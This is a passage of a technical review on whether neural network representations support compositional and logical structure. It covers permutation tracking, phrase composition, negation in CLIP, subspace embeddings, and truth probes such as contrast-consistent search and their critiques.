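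The main weakness is that An and Du define the representation of a combined command as the average of the vectors for its parts. The target for "jump twice" is therefore halfway between the vectors at "jump" and "twice". If these are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the target is (1, 2). An operator that receives both vectors can predict the target perfectly by averaging them, whatever the network has learned, even if its weights are random. This applies to the sequence error, whose operator receives both parts, and to the version of the modifier error used in training.

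In An and Du's general definition of the modifier error, the operator predicts the vector at "twice" from only the vector at "jump". Random extra words probably make the vector at "twice" vary more between commands, so this error could rise with noise even if the network combined the two words just as well as before.

The nonzero measured errors don't rule out an automatic solution. An and Du's figures include the error of a purely bilinear operator, which can't compute an average because doubling both inputs quadruples its output. Reporting each family separately, for both trained and untrained networks, would show how much of the result is automatic. A stricter test would run the model on "jump" and on "jump twice" separately and compare the vectors at the last word of each.

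Mean accuracy fell by only about five percentage points over the range of noise. Noise affects both homomorphism error and accuracy, so the curve doesn't show that homomorphism error could identify the better of two models trained with the same noise. Even the models with the lowest homomorphism error failed on more than half of the longer commands.

The training experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the error directly, but training could have reduced both errors partly by shrinking the vectors. Halving every vector in a network cuts the squared error to a quarter. An and Du compared their method only with ordinary training. A useful control would add a similar penalty that pairs each command with the wrong modified version. If that raised accuracy by the same amount, the benefit would not come from composition.

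### How models track permutations

Researchers can list the algorithms that would solve a task and work out what pattern each would produce in the network's vectors, instead of computing one score for composition. Li, Guo and Andreas did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Their models received a series of permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects and had to predict the order of the objects after each one. The five-object version is closely related to logic because evaluating Boolean formulas can be reduced to it.

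Each permutation has a parity, which is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes to produce. The parity of a series depends only on how many of its permutations are odd, so a model can compute it without keeping track of the order they came in. Li and colleagues considered four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Method | Where a probe should find the final order | Where a probe should find parity |
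|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one permutation per layer | One step further along the series at each layer | With the order, or not at all |
| Parallel | Combine all of them in a fixed number of layers | At the same layer for every length | At the same layer for every length |
| Associative | Combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs | Twice as far along the series at each layer | With the order, or not at all |
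| Parity-associative | Find the parity first, then combine the rest in pairs | Twice as far along the series at each layer | At an early layer for every length |

To find out what the models use, Li and colleagues also used patching, a form of interchange intervention. They changed the first permutation in a series, which changed the correct answer. They then ran the model on the altered series but, at one layer, restored the original vectors at every position up to a chosen point. If the model gave its original answer, the restored vectors carried the information about the first permutation.

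With eight permutations and the associative algorithm, position 2 holds the combined effect of the first two permutations after one layer. Position 4 holds that of the first four after two layers, and position 8 holds that of all eight after three. To recover the original answer, the researchers would therefore have to restore the vectors up to position 2, then 4, then 8 at deeper layers. With the sequential algorithm, they would have to restore only one more position per layer. In the parity-associative algorithm, parity reaches the last position early, so restoring the earlier vectors at a middle layer would bring back the rest of the answer but leave the parity wrong.

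The models fell into two groups. The first group's results matched the associative algorithm, and the second group's matched the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the other two algorithms. Probing and patching always put a given model in the same group. Models in the second group also had attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that attended mainly to odd permutations, while no model in the first group did. Models in the first group generally stayed accurate on longer series. Some models ended up in different groups even though they differed only in the order of their training data.

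This is more informative than a single error score because each algorithm implies several predictions that could have failed. A model that combines neighbours in pairs must have an operation that turns the vectors for two stretches of the series into a vector for the combined stretch, as the homomorphism equation requires. But Li and colleagues did not fit this operation, and they note that the patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient to prove that a model uses it.

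In many of the associative models, a linear probe could find the final order of the objects but not its parity, although the order determines the parity. This is possible if, for example, the vectors for the six orders of three objects sit at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating. A linear probe can then identify every corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones.

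*PermuFormer* (2026) describes a similar case in another model trained on permutations. A linear probe could recover a permutation's length (the number of pairs of items in reversed order) from the model's initial representation of the prompt. Parity is just whether that length is even or odd, but the probe could recover it only after the model had started generating further tokens. A linear probe can check whether a length is above a threshold, but that doesn't separate even numbers from odd ones.

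### Partial knowledge of the state

A model that gets an answer wrong may still have tracked part of it. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on a related task and examined their answers late in each series. Four objects have 24 possible orders, 12 even and 12 odd. The models got the parity right more than 99% of the time, but in those cases they chose the correct order only about 8.3% of the time, or one in 12. They had kept the parity and were choosing at random among the 12 orders that shared it. In one run, five million training updates did not change this.

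Zhang and Li also prove which kinds of partial knowledge a model can combine. Suppose a model stores only the position of object A. It can then process one permutation at a time, because the next permutation specifies where the object in that position moves, but it can't combine summaries of two stretches of a series. If the first stretch moves A from position 1 to position 2, the model needs the second stretch's effect on the object in position 2, but its summary of that stretch covers only an object that starts in position 1. Parity can be combined either way. A model that stores only A's position would therefore pass a test that adds one permutation at a time and fail a test that joins longer stretches, so a test of compositional structure should include both.

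Recurrent networks, which read a series one item at a time and update a stored vector, did learn summaries of the first kind. Zhang and Li trained six of them on the 60 even permutations of five objects. All six first tracked the positions of two objects, then later reached nearly perfect accuracy. Two objects can occupy 20 possible pairs of positions, and each pair fits three even permutations, so accuracy in the first stage was about one in three.

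To find where the networks stored this information, Zhang and Li averaged the stored vectors for each of the 20 pairs and looked for the directions in which the averages differed. Three directions were enough in four networks, and seven in the other two. They then replaced only the part of a vector along these directions with the same part from a run on another series. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions matched the pair of positions from the other series, updated by the permutations that followed.

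In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 five-sided faces. Each input permutation approximately rotated the averages, and the rotation for two permutations in a row was close to the product of their separate rotations. Zhang and Li therefore have evidence that the information is present, that a simple operation organises it, and that the network uses it. But the rotations describe only the averages, because individual vectors vary around them and don't rotate in the same way.

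### Unit tests for concepts

In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick took conditions that the philosopher Fodor set out in 1998 for something to count as a concept and wrote them as unit tests for neural networks. Programmers use unit tests, which are short checks, to verify one function at a time. A simple symbolic program would pass all of Lovering and Pavlick's tests. Their image classes had invented names, such as "dax" for smooth ovals in a horizontal row.

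| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing only the shape, layout or outline in an image changes the predicted class correctly | About 98% accuracy |
| Types | One detector for a concept also works on classes it has not seen | Passed, with about 75% accuracy if the detector trained on only one class per concept |
| Modularity | Erasing one concept leaves the others detectable | Mostly passed |
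| Causality | Erasing a concept makes the classifier guess about that concept | Failed |

The failure may occur because the networks combine the simple concepts in earlier layers and the classifier then uses only the result. To check this, Lovering and Pavlick compared two ways of predicting the class at each layer: combining the outputs of the concept detectors, and training a new classifier on the whole representation. The two had similar accuracy, as this explanation would predict, but for most networks they made different mistakes on individual images until the final layer. The result is inconclusive because both methods might be guessing on hard images, but it shows why a test should compare individual predictions as well as average accuracy.

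Their tests cover only unordered combinations of properties, so a network could pass them all and still confuse "John loves the girl" with "the girl loves John". Researchers have since studied similar questions with better tools than the earlier erasure method. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies a newer erasure method to test whether a model's syntactic features affect how it handles new combinations. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) identified the circuit that a small transformer uses to infer compositional rules. They confirmed its role by disabling parts of it, and changed the model's behaviour predictably by editing its activations.

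### From toy grammars to large models

Flaws in a test carry over to large models more reliably than findings about how small models work do. A network that gives every input the same vector has a tree reconstruction error of zero, whatever its size. An operator that fits random codes in a language of 625 objects can't be trusted on a large model, where nobody knows the right answer. Small models are therefore useful for checking whether a test gives false passes before anyone uses it on a large one.

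It is less clear that large models use the same algorithms. Li and colleagues found the associative and parity-associative patterns in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, including versions that had already trained on ordinary text. But they had trained these models on permutations before finding the patterns, and they leave open whether models use the same algorithms to follow situations described in natural language. Models may not, because transformers can look back over their whole input and so can often retrieve an answer without tracking a changing state, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out. To say where the keys are at the end of a story, for example, a model may only need to find the last sentence that mentions them.

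Chance can also affect what a small model learns. If the order of the training data can decide which algorithm it learns, a result from one large model may not apply to the next version. Developers rarely train a large model several times to check.

Testing with fitted operators is also harder on a large model, because a linear map on the model's vectors can usually fit a few hundred sentences exactly, whatever the targets. A low error is therefore evidence of a shared operation only if the tester measures it on combinations not used to fit the operator.

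## Negation, conjunction and phrase meaning in pretrained embeddings

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, fitted operators to four pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and computed a version of tree reconstruction error for each. They used 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English texts. That is far too many phrases for a linear map to fit arbitrary targets exactly.

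### Predicting a phrase's vector from its parts

Liu and Neubig split each phrase in two, for example "green eggs and ham" into "green eggs" and "and ham", and obtained one vector for the phrase and one for each part. They used either the vector at a single summary position or the average over all positions. They then fitted several rules for predicting the phrase's vector and tested them on phrases left out of the fitting. The rules included copying one part's vector, adding the two vectors, and a small neural network. A weighted sum plus a constant usually did best. For BERT's summary vectors it was

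r(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12 r(green eggs) + 20 r(and ham) + β

where β is the constant, and the weights 12 and 20 are the same for every phrase.

The predicted and actual vectors were very similar, but even unrelated phrases have similar vectors in these models, because the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Liu and Neubig therefore divided each prediction's distance from the correct vector by its distance from a random phrase's vector. The weighted sum still did best in most cases. For averaged vectors, part of this success follows from the averaging itself, much as it did for An and Du's averaged commands.

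If prediction error measured compositionality, it would be higher for idioms, whose meanings don't follow from their parts. To check this, Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with three phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. For example, they matched "sail under false colors" with phrases such as "distribute among poor parishioners". Three annotators also rated about a thousand phrases for compositionality, and the models' errors mostly did not correlate with these ratings. Names of people, places and organisations tended to have higher errors, as expected, but so did ordinary article-noun phrases when the researchers used summary vectors.

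Even if phrase vectors fit the weighted-sum rule perfectly, that would not show that they encode truth conditions. Under the rule, replacing "and q" with "or q" changes the vector of "p and q" by the same amount whatever p is, but in a truth table the change from p∧q to p∨q depends on p. A linear probe therefore could not recover the truth-table columns from vectors that fit the rule exactly, though a nonlinear probe might.

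### The case against negation in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of length 1, and the cosine between an image vector and a text vector measures how well the image matches the text. A search engine built on CLIP tends to return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat".

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no amount of training could fix this. It lists the conditions an ideal space would meet and claims to prove that a space that handles objects correctly must fail on attributes, spatial relations and negation. In the examples below, "closer" means a higher cosine similarity.

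| Topic | Conditions | What the proof derives |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A cat image is closer to "cat" than to "dog". An image of a cat and a dog is closer to "cat" than to "horse". Two cat images that differ in colour or position are closer to each other than to a dog image. | Assumed to hold |
| Attributes | Different colours give different vectors. A red cat is closer to "red" than a black cat is. "Red cat, black dog" and "black cat, red dog" have different image vectors. | The last two images have the same vector |
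| Space | Different locations and different relations give different vectors. Images that share a location or relation are closer than images that don't. | An image can't be closer both to one that shares its locations and to one that shares its relation |
| Negation | "Cat" is further from "not cat" than any other text is. A cat image is further from "not cat" than from "dog". "Not cat" and "not dog" are closer to each other than "cat" and "dog" are. | The last condition fails |

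The last condition for negation is included because many images contain neither a cat nor a dog, so "not cat" and "not dog" are often both true.

The proof for negation starts with M object concepts that all differ from one another equally. Their vectors then form a regular simplex, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(M−1) and all the vectors add up to zero. Three concepts, for example, point in directions 120 degrees apart. Write i(x) for the image vector of concept x and t(¬x) for the text vector of "not x". Kang and colleagues place t(¬x) where its total similarity to images of the other concepts, minus its similarity to the image of x, is as large as possible. Because the image vectors add up to zero, this quantity equals −2 t(¬x)·i(x), which is largest when

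t(¬x) = −i(x)

If negation is represented by reversing a word's vector, "not cat" and "not dog" have the same cosine similarity as "cat" and "dog", because reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged. The similarity between the negated phrases should be higher.

This derivation shows that one particular placement fails, but the conditions don't require that placement. They are inequalities, and other placements satisfy them. Suppose image and text vectors for the same concept coincide, and let n be a vector of length 1 at right angles to all of them. Now place "not x" at

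t(¬x) = −0.6 t(x) + 0.8 n

With three concepts, "cat" has a cosine of −0.6 with "not cat", −0.5 with "dog" and 0.3 with "not dog". "Not cat" and "not dog" have a cosine of 0.46. These values meet every listed condition for negation, and the object vectors are unchanged. The same formula works for any larger number of concepts, because Kang and colleagues assume at least as many dimensions as concepts, and a simplex uses one fewer, which leaves a dimension free.

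The argument about attributes has a similar gap. It assumes that each colour adds the same vector to any object and that a scene is the sum of its objects, which makes the vectors for "red cat, black dog" and "black cat, red dog" identical. But the condition requires only that the two vectors differ, and a tiny shift in one of them would make them differ without breaking any of the other inequalities. Kang and colleagues added random noise to their construction and found that the two vectors stayed nearly identical. That is a reasonable practical concern, but it doesn't show that the condition is impossible to meet.

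A stricter condition for negation fails. Kang and colleagues note that "not cat" correctly describes every image without a cat, so its cosine with all of them should be near 1. In a simplex of M concepts, no vector can have a cosine above 1/(M−1) with all the concepts other than cat, a limit of about 0.001 for a thousand concepts. Cosine can therefore rank the cat images last for "not cat", but it can't give all the other images a high score.

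### A consistent direction for "not"

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested how CLIP's text vectors handle negation. For queries such as "a cat", CLIP scored an image with the object above an image without it 88% of the time. For queries such as "no cat", the order should reverse, but the image without the object scored higher in only 11.2% of comparisons. For five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them specifically for negation, the figure was between 9.3% and 19.0%.

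Adding "not" to an object's name shifts CLIP's text vector in a fairly consistent direction. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for each name, such as "cat", from the vector for its negation, "not cat", and found that the average pairwise cosine between the differences was 0.62. Scoring images against the difference alone ranked them correctly 70% of the time. But the difference was only 31% as long as the full vector, so "cat" and "not cat" have a cosine of about 0.95. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes negation but that the scoring rule does not use it.

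If "not" added the same vector d to every object's name, negation would still fail, because each image's score would change by the same amount for "not cat" as for "not dog". Suppose a cat image scores 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and a dog image scores the reverse. For "not cat" to favor the dog image, d must raise that image's score by at least 0.1 more than the cat image's. "Not dog" requires the opposite, so no choice of d can satisfy both. Negation has to subtract something specific to the object, as −0.6 t(x) does in the formula above.

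One of Alshehri and colleagues' controls supports this. They isolated the part of each negated text vector that is at right angles to the vector of the object's name. This part alone ordered 65% of image pairs correctly. When they swapped these parts between objects, for example using the part from "not dog" for "not cat", the figure fell to 51%, about chance. The useful information was specific to each object, even though the parts from different objects had a cosine similarity of about 0.65.

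The scoring rule can't fully explain the failure on "neither a cat nor a dog". Alshehri and colleagues removed everything that the separate vectors for "cat" and "dog" could account for and ranked images by the remainder. This ranking put images without either object first in only 17% of comparisons, because the remainder tracked whether the objects were prominent rather than whether they were absent. Strengthening the remainder therefore doesn't help, whereas strengthening the corresponding part for single negations raised accuracy from 12% to about 66%. The phrase "not a cat and not a dog" failed in the same way, so grammar wasn't the cause.

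Both papers argue that a single similarity score handles negation badly and that fine-tuning doesn't reliably help. They disagree about why. Kang and colleagues think no suitable arrangement of vectors exists, while Alshehri and colleagues think the vectors mostly contain the necessary information. The −0.6/0.8 formula counts against the stronger version of each claim. A text encoder that followed it would rank images correctly for single negations using the ordinary cosine score, but CLIP's encoder has not learned to place its vectors that way.

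For some other operations, the dot product is a real obstacle. If each object adds its own fixed vector to an image, then the scores of a cat image and a dog image always add up to the scores of an image with both and an image with neither. No text vector can then rank the two one-object images above the other two, as "a cat or a dog but not both" requires. (CLIP rescales its vectors to length 1, so this holds only approximately.)

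The proposed remedies differ too. Kang and colleagues compare every word with every image patch and train a small network on the resulting grid. This raised accuracy on a four-choice negation benchmark from 41.5% to 48.6%. Alshehri and colleagues keep CLIP's vectors and do the logic outside the model. They convert each object's score into a probability p, use 1 − p if the query negates the object, combine the results according to the connective, and use the outcome to correct the original score. Their own benchmark asks which of two captions fits an image, such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle" for an image with only a car. Plain CLIP scored 58.3% and the corrected version 85.5%, while Kang and colleagues' method scored 53.6%, little better than guessing.

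The 85.5% result is evidence that CLIP's vectors contain information about which objects are present, but not that they support Boolean operations, because the benchmark supplied each caption's logical form and ordinary formulas performed the operations. Equivalent queries, such as "neither A nor B" and "not A and not B", received scores that differed by more than 0.001 in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For CLIP, the figure was 90% with or without the correction. That threshold is strict, though, and a difference of 0.001 may not change any ranking.

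### Boxes and subspaces

If single vectors are awkward for logic, an encoder could assign each sentence a region instead. One option is a box, which in two dimensions is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Where two rectangles overlap, the overlap is also a rectangle, so it can represent "and". The area outside a rectangle is not a rectangle, so a box can't represent "not" in the same way.

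*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents phrases as subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin. "And" is the intersection, the set of vectors in both subspaces. "Not" is the orthogonal complement, the set of vectors at right angles to every vector in the subspace. "Or" is the smallest subspace that contains both. In the paper's example, "man on a boat" is the plane through the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and "is fishing" is the plane through the first and third. Their intersection is the first axis, which represents a man fishing on a boat. The complement of "man on a boat" is the third axis.

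A premise entails a hypothesis when its subspace lies inside the hypothesis's subspace. To measure this by degrees, Moreira and colleagues use the matrix P that projects vectors onto a subspace. For a premise p and a hypothesis h, the inclusion score is

Tr(PₚPₕ) / Tr(Pₚ)

where Tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 1 if the premise lies entirely inside the hypothesis and 0 if the two are at right angles. "Man on a boat" scores 1/2 for "is fishing", since one of its two axes lies in that plane.

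Moreira and colleagues trained language encoders to produce subspaces, using a standard set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The training pairs contained no explicit "and" or "not" operations on subspaces. They built 600 test items from 150 premises by combining hypotheses, such as "people are eating" and not "people are sitting on the grass". They compared the subspaces with ordinary sentence vectors, averaging two vectors for "and" and subtracting one from the other for "and not". The results are AUCs, the chance that an entailed item scores above a contradicted one, so guessing gives 50%.

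| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Boxes | 90–92% | Not available |
| Subspaces | 95–97% | 90–96% |

The researchers applied each operation to finished representations, so no encoder processed the word "not". The 49–69% therefore measures how well vector subtraction works as negation, and subtraction was never a promising candidate. The subspace result follows partly from the definitions. The matrix for "not h" is I − Pₕ, where I is the identity matrix, so the inclusion score for "not h" is 1 minus the score for h. Training already pushes contradicted hypotheses towards a score of 0, which pushes their negations towards 1. A stronger baseline for vectors would classify the two hypotheses separately and combine the probabilities, as Alshehri and colleagues do for images.

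Subspaces also violate some laws of Boolean logic. The exact operations violate distributivity, and the smooth approximations that Moreira and colleagues use for training violate further laws. These approximations allow values between 0 and 1 for entries that would be 0 or 1 in an exact projection. They compute "and" by multiplying the matrices, and "or" by adding the matrices and subtracting their product.

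| Law | Exact subspaces | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| "Not not A" equals A | Holds | Holds |
| "Not (A and B)" equals "not A or not B" | Holds | Holds |
| "A and A" equals A | Holds | Approximate |
| "A and not A" is impossible | Holds | Approximate |
| "A and B" equals "B and A" | Holds | Can fail |
| "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" | Can fail | Can fail |

Three lines in a plane can violate the last law, distributivity. Let B be the horizontal axis, "not B" the vertical axis, and A the diagonal between them. "B or not B" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or not B)" is A. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so "A and B" and "A and not B" each contain only the zero vector, and so does "(A and B) or (A and not B)". If A were "the man is on a boat" and B were "he is fishing", the man could be on a boat, but "on a boat and fishing" and "on a boat and not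 fishing" would both be impossible.

Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed subspaces as a logic for quantum mechanics in 1936. The failure of distributivity was part of the appeal there, but it is a defect for ordinary sentences. Distributivity holds if every subspace is spanned by axes chosen from one shared perpendicular set, as in the example of the man on the boat. A truth table can be represented this way with one axis for each row, though this takes 2ⁿ axes for n atoms. To check whether two trained subspaces share such a set of axes, a tester can multiply their projection matrices in both orders. The products are equal exactly when they do.

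### When similarity misleads

Most of these measurements depend on a cosine or a distance, which can be misleading even in a fixed set of coordinates. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector at a special summary position. These two vectors were very similar in RoBERTa but almost at right angles in Electra and DeBERTa. Yet when they trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 linguistic tasks, the two vectors performed very differently in RoBERTa and about equally well in Electra and DeBERTa.

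Small examples show how both can happen. Suppose the third number in a vector records whether a sentence is negated, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of about 0.01, but a probe that reads the third number correctly classifies both as negated. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although only the first represents a negated sentence. Something like the first case seems to occur in Electra. A network that Nastase and Merlo trained to detect sentence structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other kind, although the two were nearly at right angles.

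Cosine similarity mostly reflects the features that account for most of the variance in the vectors, which may not be the features that matter for the task. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way to produce its outputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the easy property first. When the researchers trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

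This also affected a common method of comparing networks, which checks whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. By this measure, a network trained on both properties closely resembled networks trained only on the easy one and hardly resembled those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property were not particularly similar even to each other.

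Logical relations are often nonlinear in this sense. For example, whether exactly one of two statements is true isn't a linear function of their truth values. If language models have the same bias, a sentence's topic and wording could account for most of its vector, and its logical form for very little. A rule like Liu and Neubig's could then predict phrase vectors accurately and still get the logic wrong. In CLIP, a prediction that always left out "not" would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the correct vector.

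Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data it can't read, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result to get the correct answer. Modern schemes can evaluate any Boolean formula this way, so every logical operation has an exact counterpart on the encrypted values. Yet the similarities between those values don't provide any information about the data.

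A much simpler code, which isn't secure, shows how an encoding can preserve operations without preserving distances. It encodes a whole number x as the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 17. The codes for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 9, 10, 13, 5 and 15, so neighbouring numbers can have distant codes. But adding two numbers always corresponds to multiplying their codes and taking the remainder after dividing by 17. For 2 + 3, the product is 9 × 10 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 5, the code for 5. A researcher who looked only at distances would find little sign of addition, and one who fitted linear operators would wrongly conclude that the code doesn't support it.

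The possibility of encryption doesn't mean that training produces it, and a network can't keep its answer encrypted all the way through. If its last step is linear, as in Lampinen and colleagues' network and most language models, the answer must be linearly decodable by the time it reaches that step. The hard property in their network was also linearly decodable, so a probe trained to find it could have done so even though the property accounted for only 5% of the variance.

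## Truth probes tested under negation, conjunction and disjunction

A probe can find a property that similarity scores miss, so researchers looking for logical structure often train probes to detect truth. Truth tables specify how the truth of a compound statement depends on its parts, which makes the test easy to state:

1. Give a language model simple statements with known truth values, such as "Bhopal is in India", and record the vector at the last token of each.
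2. Train a probe to tell the vectors of true statements from those of false ones.
3. Apply the same probe to negated statements and to statements joined by "and" or "or", and compare its verdicts with the truth tables.

A probe that labels "Bhopal is in India" true should label "Bhopal is not in India" false. Since Lima is in Peru, the probe should also label "Bhopal is in India and Lima is in Chile" false and "Bhopal is in India or Lima is in Chile" true.

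Most studies report an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC above, on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels, because people can't label the answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version is true. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and does the same for "No", which stops the probe from simply detecting the last word. It then trains a linear probe to minimise the average of

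[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term also requires one of the two to be close to 0. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two labellings, and suggested using conjunctions to choose between them. This can work because swapping the labels would make "and" behave like "or".

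Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The consistency requirement may contribute little, because a simpler method that ignores it reached 70.1%. That method takes the main direction of variation in the differences between the "Yes" and "No" vectors.

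### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is compatible with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

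The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its outputs depend only on the number of letters.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that we can change any probe's verdicts on any questions without changing a slightly modified version of its loss. For each question whose verdict we want to change, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The original second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. The modified version instead squares the smallest distance from either probability to 0 or 1, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

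The theorems cover probes of any complexity. They don't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews when applied to the language model Chinchilla. Many CCS runs instead identified the added word perfectly.

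In a second experiment, the prompts included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have tracked Alice's opinion, or it may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in her opinion. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her answer on company questions, though they worked well on other topics.

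Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the correct answer, but the attempt to identify it using consistency failed. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

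### Truth and polarity in a two-dimensional space

Labels don't solve the problem if the training statements are too uniform. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of CCS and of a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels. Neither classified sentences consistently when negation changed their wording. Azaria and Mitchell's training data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had trained on other negated sentences.

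Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the vector of a statement as

r ≈ μ + τ t_G + τσ t_P

Here μ is the average vector for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and σ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true, while the polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses when a statement contains "not". (If "not" shifts all vectors in the same way, as it roughly does in CLIP, μ absorbs the shift.)

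| Statement | True? | Sign of t_G | Sign of t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | Yes | + | + |
| Bhopal is in Peru | No | − | − |
| Bhopal is not in India | No | − | + |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | Yes | + | − |

The last column is positive whenever the sentence pairs Bhopal with India, with or without "not". The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, which a network could compute from word associations alone.

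On affirmative statements the two signs always agree, so a probe trained only on those can't separate the two directions and learns something like t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, moving from a false negated statement to a true one changes this probe's score by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). The probe then ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer, backwards if t_P is longer, and no better than chance if their lengths are equal. So a probe can fail under negation even when the model has a general truth direction.

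To separate the directions, Bürger and colleagues fitted them to affirmative and negated statements on several topics and tested them on a held-out topic. Testing on held-out topics matters because a least-squares fit would produce two such directions from any data. In Llama-3-8B, the general direction had AUROCs close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on German sentences and on statements with "and" or "or", none of which were used in the fitting. They found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

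### Transfer across negation in Llama models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the failure under negation comes from the probes or from the language models. They used six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish translations and general science. For each topic, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements. A probe that detected only whether words are associated would score false negated statements above true ones.

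They compared four kinds of probe: logistic regression and a support vector machine, which both fit a linear boundary; a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the average true and false vectors; and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with transfer to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
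| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The four probes gave similar results on all but the weakest models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the language models. They argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently across affirmative and negated statements. In the two-direction account, this would mean that t_G is longer relative to t_P in those models.

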